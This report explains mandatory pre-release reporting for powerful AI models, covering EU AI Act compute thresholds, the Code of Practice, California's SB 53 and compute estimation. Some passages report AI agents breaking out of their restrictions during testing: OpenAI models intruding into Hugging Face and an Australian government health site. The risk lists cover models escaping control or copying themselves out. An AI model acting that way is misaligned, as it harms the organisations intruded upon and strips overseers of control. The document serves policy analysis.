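# Mandatory Pre-Release Reporting for Powerful AI Models Outside the European Union: Compute, Capability and Company-Size Thresholds

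## What a systemic-risk obligation consists of

Pre-release reporting is a legal duty on the developer of an AI model to inform the public or a government about the model's dangers before or when outsiders can first use it. The European Union imposes this duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Three US states have enacted their own versions, and Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate too. The EU calls what these developers must assess *systemic risk*, while US legislators use a narrower term, *catastrophic risk*.

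### The model, its training and its release

A *general-purpose AI model* is trained on broad data, can do many different tasks and can be built into many companies' products. One such model may draft a contract, translate it and write the software that files it, whereas a spam filter only sorts mail. California law calls this a *foundation model* and defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks (*California SB 53*, 2025, archived by AGORA). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as equivalent.

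In ordinary use, a *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. US statutes instead define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A model can therefore meet one definition without meeting the other.

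Training is where those operations come from. A model consists of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start the weights are close to random. The training software feeds the model a piece of data, typically a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then it does the same again, an enormous number of times. *Training compute* is the total arithmetic this takes. The unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication, say, on numbers that a computer stores as a fixed count of digits with an exponent, much as a physicist writes 6.02 × 10^23. (The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the EU's AI Act, also covers assigning a value to such a number.)

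Sexton compares compute to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. How fast they move is a separate matter. The two are easy to confuse because engineers also use FLOPS to mean operations per second, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the legal thresholds that way. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second would reach a total of 10^26 operations in about 116 days. Half as many chips would take twice as long to reach that total, and the developer would owe the same duties.

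A developer starts with a very large training run on broad data. It then trains the model further by fine-tuning on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After training, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities. Before release, its staff may use the model for a while to write code or run experiments. During this *internal use*, people outside the company may not know that the model exists.

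Release comes last. California's term is "deploy", which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly for them to test does not count. In the EU, the trigger is the first supply of the model on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

These stages overlap, so a legal duty to report at release may come too late. A half-trained model may already be operating software tools by itself, as an *agent*, and so may do damage well before it is released.

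### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The EU definition of systemic risk has three elements, none of them numerical. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model and sell the results.

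California's definition has two. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. And the incident has to come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
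- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that in a human would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes some cases, including those involving information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

Suppose a political campaign uses a general-purpose model to place millions of synthetic phone calls in the week before an election, each tailored to what the campaign knows about the voter and meant to keep her at home. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyber offence. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI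 Act. Its wording on manipulation, quoted in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". EPD wanted the EU's taxonomy to name certain threats explicitly, including synthetic voice calls that discourage turnout.

The phone campaign therefore falls within systemic risk, but it is not a catastrophic risk in California because it fails both elements of the definition. Nobody dies and no property is lost, so the harm is below the threshold. Even if a riot followed and sixty people died, the campaign would not qualify, because keeping voters at home is not one of the three ways in which the incident has to come about. A model that, unsupervised, tricked people out of more than $1 billion in one incident would qualify, because the statute counts false pretences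 as theft.

The narrower definition is not obviously worse. A developer who reads the California text knows which abilities to test for, and a court knows what it has to decide. CSET complains that the AI Act's instruction to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leaves unclear what a company should do, and the Code exists largely to fill that gap. But the precision of the US numbers is partly illusory, because before release a developer must forecast whether an incident would cause more than 50 deaths, and that requires judgement under California law as much as under the EU's. The narrow definition does settle which harms a developer may leave out of its report, including distortion of elections. CSIS found the same pattern across all the state bills it compared, which set high thresholds for casualties and damage (50 to 100 deaths, $1 billion), whereas the EU list extends to rights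 violations and environmental harm.

### The five parts of an obligation

Any reporting obligation of this kind has five parts. The *trigger* determines who must report, and the *duty* is what they must do. The *recipient* is who receives the information, the *moment* is when it is due, and the *penalty* is the consequence of not providing it.

California's transparency report is a simple example. Suppose a company earned $800 million last year, has trained a foundation model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and plans to release it to customers on 1 March.

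- **Trigger.** The training compute makes the company a "frontier developer". Its revenue, being above $500 million, makes it a "large" one.
- **Duty.** It must write a report with seven basic items, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. As a large developer it must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the part that outside evaluators played, and the other steps it took under its safety framework, the written rules by which it tests models and decides on release.
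- **Recipient.** The public: the report goes on the company's website.
- **Moment.** On or before 1 March. Publication in the same minute as the release is lawful.
- **Penalty.** Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

For this company the maximum is an eighth of one per cent of a year's revenue, which is not much of a deterrent taken alone. (A false statement about catastrophic risk is a separate violation, and being caught in one would presumably cost more in reputation than in fines.)

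If the company's revenue were $300 million and everything else stayed the same, it would still be a frontier developer and would still owe the seven basic items. It would no longer owe the risk summaries, which are the part that concerns danger. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the chapter sets no fine if the smaller company publishes nothing.

The same statute also requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The summary is confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. The EU's approach to internal use is less straightforward. A recital of the AI Act (explanatory text that precedes the articles), available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts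 a developer's purely internal use of its own model from the duties under certain conditions, but provides that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to them.

### Four strengths of pre-release duty

Pre-release duties also differ in how much control they give a government over the release. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the official in charge does nothing.

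A duty to *publish*, such as California's transparency report requirement, may not involve any official. Under a duty to *file with a government*, an agency receives a document, but the release goes ahead on the planned day even if nobody there reads it. The EU Code contains such a duty. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on systemic risks before they place a model on the market. Under *notify and wait*, the developer must inform the agency and then hold the model back for a fixed period. If the agency has not responded by the end of that period, the developer may release the model. US merger control works this way, usually with a thirty-day wait. Under a duty to *obtain approval*, the developer cannot release the model until the agency approves it, as with a new medicine.

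This ranking is by control over release, not by openness. CSET points out that signatories to the EU Code publish summaries of their Model Reports only under limited conditions, so the public may learn less from an EU filing than from a web page published under California's rules. The confidential filing may still contain more detail, because it has less need for redactions. California lets developers redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

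The effectiveness of the stronger forms also depends on the agency that administers them. If the agency has nobody who can evaluate a model, a thirty-day waiting period only delays the release. The Code's rule that a developer should release a model only once its risks are acceptable is not approval in this sense, because the developer sets the criteria and judges whether it has met them.

A power to stop a model is separate from the four, and a legislature can add it to any of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The government would have to act first to use that power, whereas a reporting duty requires the developer to act first.

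### Why governments returned to the subject in 2026

These ideas predate 2026. CSIS notes that in 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, which is the form of obligation that requires approval. Attitudes then changed, and by 2025 the US federal government was trying to stop the states from legislating on AI.

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, this led the White House to briefly explore government review of the most capable systems before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that emerged in June allows companies to give the government early access to their models but does not require it.

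AI agents then entered real computer systems in a series of incidents. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that OpenAI models broke into the online resources of several outside companies, most notably Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI datasets. In June, a prototype OpenAI model still in training got past its restrictions and into a section of an Australian government health-statistics site that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it messaged a general inbox that staff check once a day. Mayger notes that the information the model reached was not sensitive personal data. The delay seems to have damaged trust as much as the intrusion did, and on 10 November the Australian government announced binding rules.

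These events support different duties. Mythos supports requiring developers to tell a government what a model can do before release, although an opponent of regulation could fairly reply that Anthropic held the model back without such a law. The Australian intrusion happened before any release, when a release report would not yet have been due, so only a duty that applies to internal use or to incidents could have covered it.

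GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is carrying out its law, makes the general case for reporting on the grounds that writing rules before there is enough evidence may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. Reports are meant to supply evidence while the legislature decides. This is a good argument for reporting, but it gives weaker support to any particular threshold.

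### Where the duties stand in December 2026

The New York and Illinois statutes are binding but not yet in force. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the start of 2027 as the effective date for both. At the federal level, Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from late November, finds voluntary arrangements and several bills that have yet to pass. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), a co-author was reworking one of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, after the November elections. Australia's plan is at an earlier stage. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) records no draft text, threshold or start date.

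| Jurisdiction | Position | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding | AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California | Binding | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| New York | Binding from 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act |
| Illinois | Binding from the start of 2027 | SB 315, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Connecticut | Binding, but narrower | Internal channels for reporting risks, and whistleblower protection |
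| South Korea | Binding | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| China | Binding | Security assessment and filing for generative AI services open to the public |
| United States (federal) | Guidance, with proposals | Voluntary testing framework and White House Accord; FRONTIER Act and other bills |
| Michigan, Massachusetts | Proposals (June 2026) | H.B. 4668; S. 2630 |
| Australia | Proposal | Government announcement of 10 November 2026 |

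## The EU's threshold and its Code of Practice

A company that brings one of the most powerful AI models to the EU market may have to send EU regulators two documents. The AI Act requires a notice that the model has crossed a threshold. The voluntary Code of Practice calls for a far longer Model Report on the model's dangers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the rules bind any *provider* that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

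### How a model crosses the threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The most advanced models set the standard for high-impact capabilities, so the standard rises whenever leading developers improve their models. Because it is hard to measure a new model against a moving standard, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Recital 111* treats compute as an approximation of capability and counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The recital calls the threshold "initial", and the Commission has the power and the duty to adjust it as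 algorithms and chips improve. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the July 2026 text.

The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can operate. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore in principle qualify because millions of people use it and it can operate their email and bank accounts.

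Once a model has high-impact capabilities, or the provider learns that it will have them, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission (the European Commission's *Article 52*). The two weeks can begin before training ends because developers plan large training runs and allocate the chips in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. They can therefore know the total compute before the run is finished. A notice may be due months before release, before anyone can test the finished model.

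The notice must include evidence that the model meets the condition, which for most developers will be a compute figure, but it doesn't have to describe any danger. It is the only document about a new model that the Act itself requires every such developer to send before release, and the Commission learns little more from it than that a very large model is coming. If a developer sends no notice, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out.

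A provider can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notice that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the case must rest on what the model can do. A developer whose 3 × 10^25 FLOP training run produced a model that scores far below its rivals could make such a case, but a developer with a highly capable model and good safeguards probably could not. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

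If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk, the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, giving new and objective reasons. If that fails, the provider may ask again six months later. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it current, leaving out trade secrets.

### The duties in Article 55

Classification brings four duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The provider must:

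- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay";
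- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

These duties are in addition to those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, such as preparing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under an open licence can be exempt from some documentation duties, but Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk.

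Article 55 does not set a number of days for reporting an incident, define when a risk is low enough, or mention a report at release. The Code fills these gaps.

### The Code's safety chapter, step by step

The Code has three chapters, and only the one on safety and security concerns systemic risk. CSET called that chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, sets out ten commitments, which amount to a cycle that a company goes through before each major release.

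The company first writes a framework that sets out how it will judge risk. For each of the main risks, it defines tiers of measurable capability, at least one of which must be higher than any the model has reached. For cyber offence, a lower tier might be helping a beginner exploit known flaws, and a higher tier might be finding unknown flaws unaided. The company states which safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must also disclose whether governments or anyone else outside the company has a say in the decision to release the model.

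**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must examine the four risks that the Code names:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:* the model makes an attack or accident much easier to bring about, or much worse.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.
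- *Harmful manipulation:* the election phone campaign described earlier is an example.

The company must then look for other risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples ranging from major accidents and loss of privacy to non-human welfare and the concentration of power.

To analyse each risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Without the second version, filters may keep evaluators from learning much about the model itself.

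The company decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results with its own criteria, adding a safety margin because tests may not have revealed everything the model can do. If the risks are unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. These requirements apply to development and internal use as well as to release.

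To secure the model, the company names the attackers it means to keep out. These must cover insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain very little by stealing it.

### The Model Report and when it arrives

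The results go into the Model Report. Its main contents are:

- the model's architecture, training, capabilities and versions, with its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's first message);
- how the company has used the model so far, including to develop or check other models;
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail;
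- all relevant test results and how the testers obtained them, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
- the safeguards, and their limitations;
- reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The requirement to include random samples is useful because a company can summarise a test flatteringly without writing anything false, and a reader who has only the summary cannot tell. Five samples are a small check, but the AI Office may ask for more.

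Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March 2027 that a planned run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and intends to release the model on 1 September. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that date, it has until 12 April to settle its framework, and then five business days to show the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must finish the Model Report before releasing the model but doesn't have to give the AI Office access until the release, so officials may receive the report on the same day that customers receive the model.

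If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send only an interim report on 1 September, with its reasons for proceeding and any important change in the risk landscape, and the rest by 22 September. The company then has to update the report whenever its justification no longer holds, and every six months if the model is among its most capable. Some exceptions apply, for instance when a more capable model will replace this one within a month.

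Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
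| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident once it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Because the deadline for the first report depends on when the company becomes aware of the incident, a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. The Code tries to counter this by requiring signatories to monitor their models and to search other sources, such as police reports and social media, for signs of incidents.

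### What signing changes

Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55 binds all providers of models with systemic risk whether or not they sign, and a fine would be for breaching the Act, not the Code. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the drafting chairs describe the chapter as one way to comply with a subset of the Act's duties.

A provider that does not follow the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Under the chapter's own terms, even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, would create a legal presumption of compliance with the duties it covers. Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on the Code.

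The Act therefore does not oblige a non-signatory to send a Model Report. The non-signatory must still give the two-week notice, carry out the assessments and file the incident reports. If asked, it must also be able to satisfy the Commission that it complies, and it may choose to write a document much like a Model Report to do so.

Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has made the same commitments on systemic risk as the full signatories but must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek is not on the list. Of the seven companies that Sexton counted at the frontier,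 five have accepted the safety chapter. Many of the other signatories are small, and the chapter matters only to the few companies that build the most advanced models.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories to the code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, because Meta declined and the Act offers another way to comply. But a company that declines has to devise its own method and finds out only afterwards whether the Commission accepts it, which may be reason enough for a cautious legal department to sign.

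### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement for models already on the market begins only in 2027.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information and, if the answers are insufficient, to evaluate a model itself. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Under Article 101 of the Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over at a turnover of €500 million, and for a company that earns €20 billion the ceiling is €600 million. (Some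 news reports give 7% or €35 million, which is the maximum for other violations of the Act.)

The incidents of summer 2026 gave the Commission an early occasion to use these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before going public about the break-ins their models had committed during testing, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At the end of August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab 48 instead applies the figure of 30 to the safety and security requests. Mondaq's account is more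 detailed and more plausible, because far fewer than 30 companies are known to build frontier models.

The Commission did not publish the names of the recipients. In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. The article describes a request for information, which may precede formal proceedings but does not establish a violation. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

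The Act's scope is already disputed in this first case. The models that broke into other companies' systems were still in testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports their reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

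The Commission can also point to the Act's text. Article 52 requires notice of models that have not finished training, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. Neither provision would make much sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. Under the official's compromise, the Act would begin to apply when a model escapes, so the duty to assess and reduce the risk of escape would begin too late to prevent it, and only the duty to report the incident would be of much use. Companies that signed the Code have gone further by committing to assess risks throughout development.

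Internal use is less contested. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules cover a model if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps the company's researchers build the next model might not meet either condition.

### The main objections

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code is more specific than the Act, which mentions neither capability forecasts nor free access for outside evaluators. But a guide has to add detail to Article 55 to be useful, and a company that dislikes the additions can comply with the Act in another way.

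The complaint about uncertainty is stronger for the breadth of systemic risk. Developers know roughly how to test whether a model helps to make a pathogen, but much less about how to test whether it concentrates power. The Code requires full analysis of a candidate risk only if it meets all three elements of the Act's definition of systemic risk, and most of the vaguer candidates will probably fail one of them. Some uncertainty remains, however, because the company makes this judgment first and the Commission may later disagree. When the final Code appeared in July 2025, before Meta refused to sign, Virkkunen said that AI stakeholders had helped to design it and that it met their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Their involvement does not show that the duties are clear, but five frontier companies later signed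 the Code, which suggests that those companies found the duties tolerable.

A full assessment before every release is a lot of work for a company that releases several models a year. Samwald and colleagues removed some of that work. A company may reuse earlier assessments that still apply, cover several related models in one report, and skip some steps for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one it has already assessed. Smaller companies may provide less detail. The remaining work falls mainly on new flagship models, which regulators know the least about.

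The most serious doubt is whether the AI Office can use what it receives. Just before enforcement began, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the office and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The office can also consult the scientific panel, whose 60 members include Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the drafting of the safety chapter. The Commission's secure environments for testing models itself were still in preparation in September 2026, which leaves it heavily dependent on the developers' own results. The Code's timetable makes the staff shortage more serious. If a Model Report arrives on release day and officials need three weeks to read it, the model will be in public use for that whole time before the office can object.

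## Thresholds based on training compute

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP both use training compute as a proxy for danger, which a law on dangerous models would ideally measure directly. Developers know how much compute they will use before they train a model. However, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, they often learn what the model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it.

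### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that companies can prepare early if they expect to cross it, for example by tightening security around a model while it is still in training. Bommasani and colleagues compare compute with other measures a legislature could use, such as test results, which exist only after training, and user numbers, which exist only after release.

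Training compute is also a count of operations, so it leaves less room for dispute than a phrase like "high-impact capabilities". Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that the count can be compared across different chips and software, and that a developer can't easily reduce it without weakening the model.

The third reason is that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, by Belfield's figures, and GPT-4 was better at almost everything. This reflects what researchers call a *scaling law*, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. But that error is an average, and a particular ability, such as writing working attack code, may appear quite suddenly as models grow. Compute is therefore a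 fair guide to a model's overall strength but a weaker guide to whether it can do a specific dangerous thing.

Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. In September 2024, Belfield expected regulators to deal with five to ten very large companies, each carrying out a frontier training run once or twice a year. He expected compliance to cost these companies little compared with training. He also assumed that the threshold would rise over time, but so far neither the EU nor California has raised its threshold.

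### How 10^26 became the American number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first legal instrument to use a compute threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training runs, the security of their models and the results of their safety tests to the federal government. The order also covered large computing clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the cut-off as 10^20 operations per second, combined with fast networking. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

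For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Specialised biological models need far less compute, and some might help to design a pathogen. According to an analysis that Pistillo and colleagues cite, a general model using just under 10^26 operations could be trained on every known protein sequence without triggering either threshold, because its data would not be primarily biological. A regulator would also have struggled to check what share of the data was biological.

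No known model had exceeded 10^26 when the order appeared. The figure was roughly five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models, whereas the EU's threshold already covered GPT-4. Nobody derived either number from a measurement of danger. In 2023, two witnesses from RAND, a US research institute, testified to Senate committees, and one proposed 10^26 while the other proposed 10^27. Proposals for international agreements vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, but only four give figures. Their thresholds range from 10^22 to 10^25 for licensing or monitoring, and from 10^24 to 10^27 for an outright ban.

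President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislature had already used its threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a bill introduced in February 2024. The bill initially used that threshold alone. The version that passed covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. It set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for anyone who fine-tuned a covered model.

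The cost test would have changed the bill's reach over time without an amendment. If cheaper chips had cut the cost of 10^26 operations to $60 million, the bill would no longer have covered a developer just over the compute threshold. That would have protected smaller companies, but it would also have exempted a model from oversight because it was cheaper to build, even though the cost of building a model has no bearing on how dangerous it is.

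Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations, drops its training-cost test and adds a company-revenue test for the heavier duties. New York uses the same compute threshold.

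### Estimating the compute of a model

The standard estimate for a language model needs only two numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* is another word for the model's weights, and a *token* is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from the training procedure. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more. (The formula leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text, usually a small share of the total.)

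The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 49 billion. Using the full trillion in the formula would overestimate the compute about twentyfold.

Training the model with 49 billion active parameters takes 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations per token. It would therefore reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 340 trillion. The first amount is realistic for a large training run. In 2025, Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models. The second is far more text than developers have reported using. To reach 10^26, a developer would more likely build a bigger model,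 which would need 490 billion active parameters if trained on 34 trillion tokens.

The formula agrees well with published estimates. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model with 405 billion parameters, all active, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. For this model, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and the research organisation Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of large models.

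### What belongs in the total

The formula covers one pass over one body of text. Developers now do much more than that, and whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on what they include in the compute total.

Reinforcement learning is the most common complication. Suppose the model with 49 billion active parameters is trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main training run, which takes 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It then generates 3.5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to problems and is trained on them. This further training adds 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves the total slightly below the EU threshold. But generating the attempts also took about two operations per parameter per token, or 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP in all. If the developer includes that, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission. The AI Act's recital supports including it, since it refers to all activities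 "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment.

Generating *synthetic data*, text that one model writes to train another, can take more compute than all other parts of training. If a large model with 500 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, generating them takes 10^25 FLOP. Training a 49-billion-parameter model on that text takes only 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model exceeds the EU threshold only if the developer counts the compute used to generate the data, as the recital requires. A developer that obtains the text from another company's model may not know how much compute that was.

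In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and may acquire much of the teacher's ability with a hundredth of the compute. Counting only the student's training makes it look harmless, but counting the teacher's as well would put nearly every small model that a frontier company makes this way over the threshold, including many harmless ones. Neither method seems right for every student. Bommasani and colleagues list distillation and synthetic data among the practices that complicate compute accounting.

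Developers also modify models that others have trained. For example, a company might download an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and use another 4 × 10^25 operations to improve it.

- Under SB 1047, the improved model would have been covered if the additional compute cost more than $10 million.
- Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original compute. It has used 27%, so it does not.
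- Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so this one is not.

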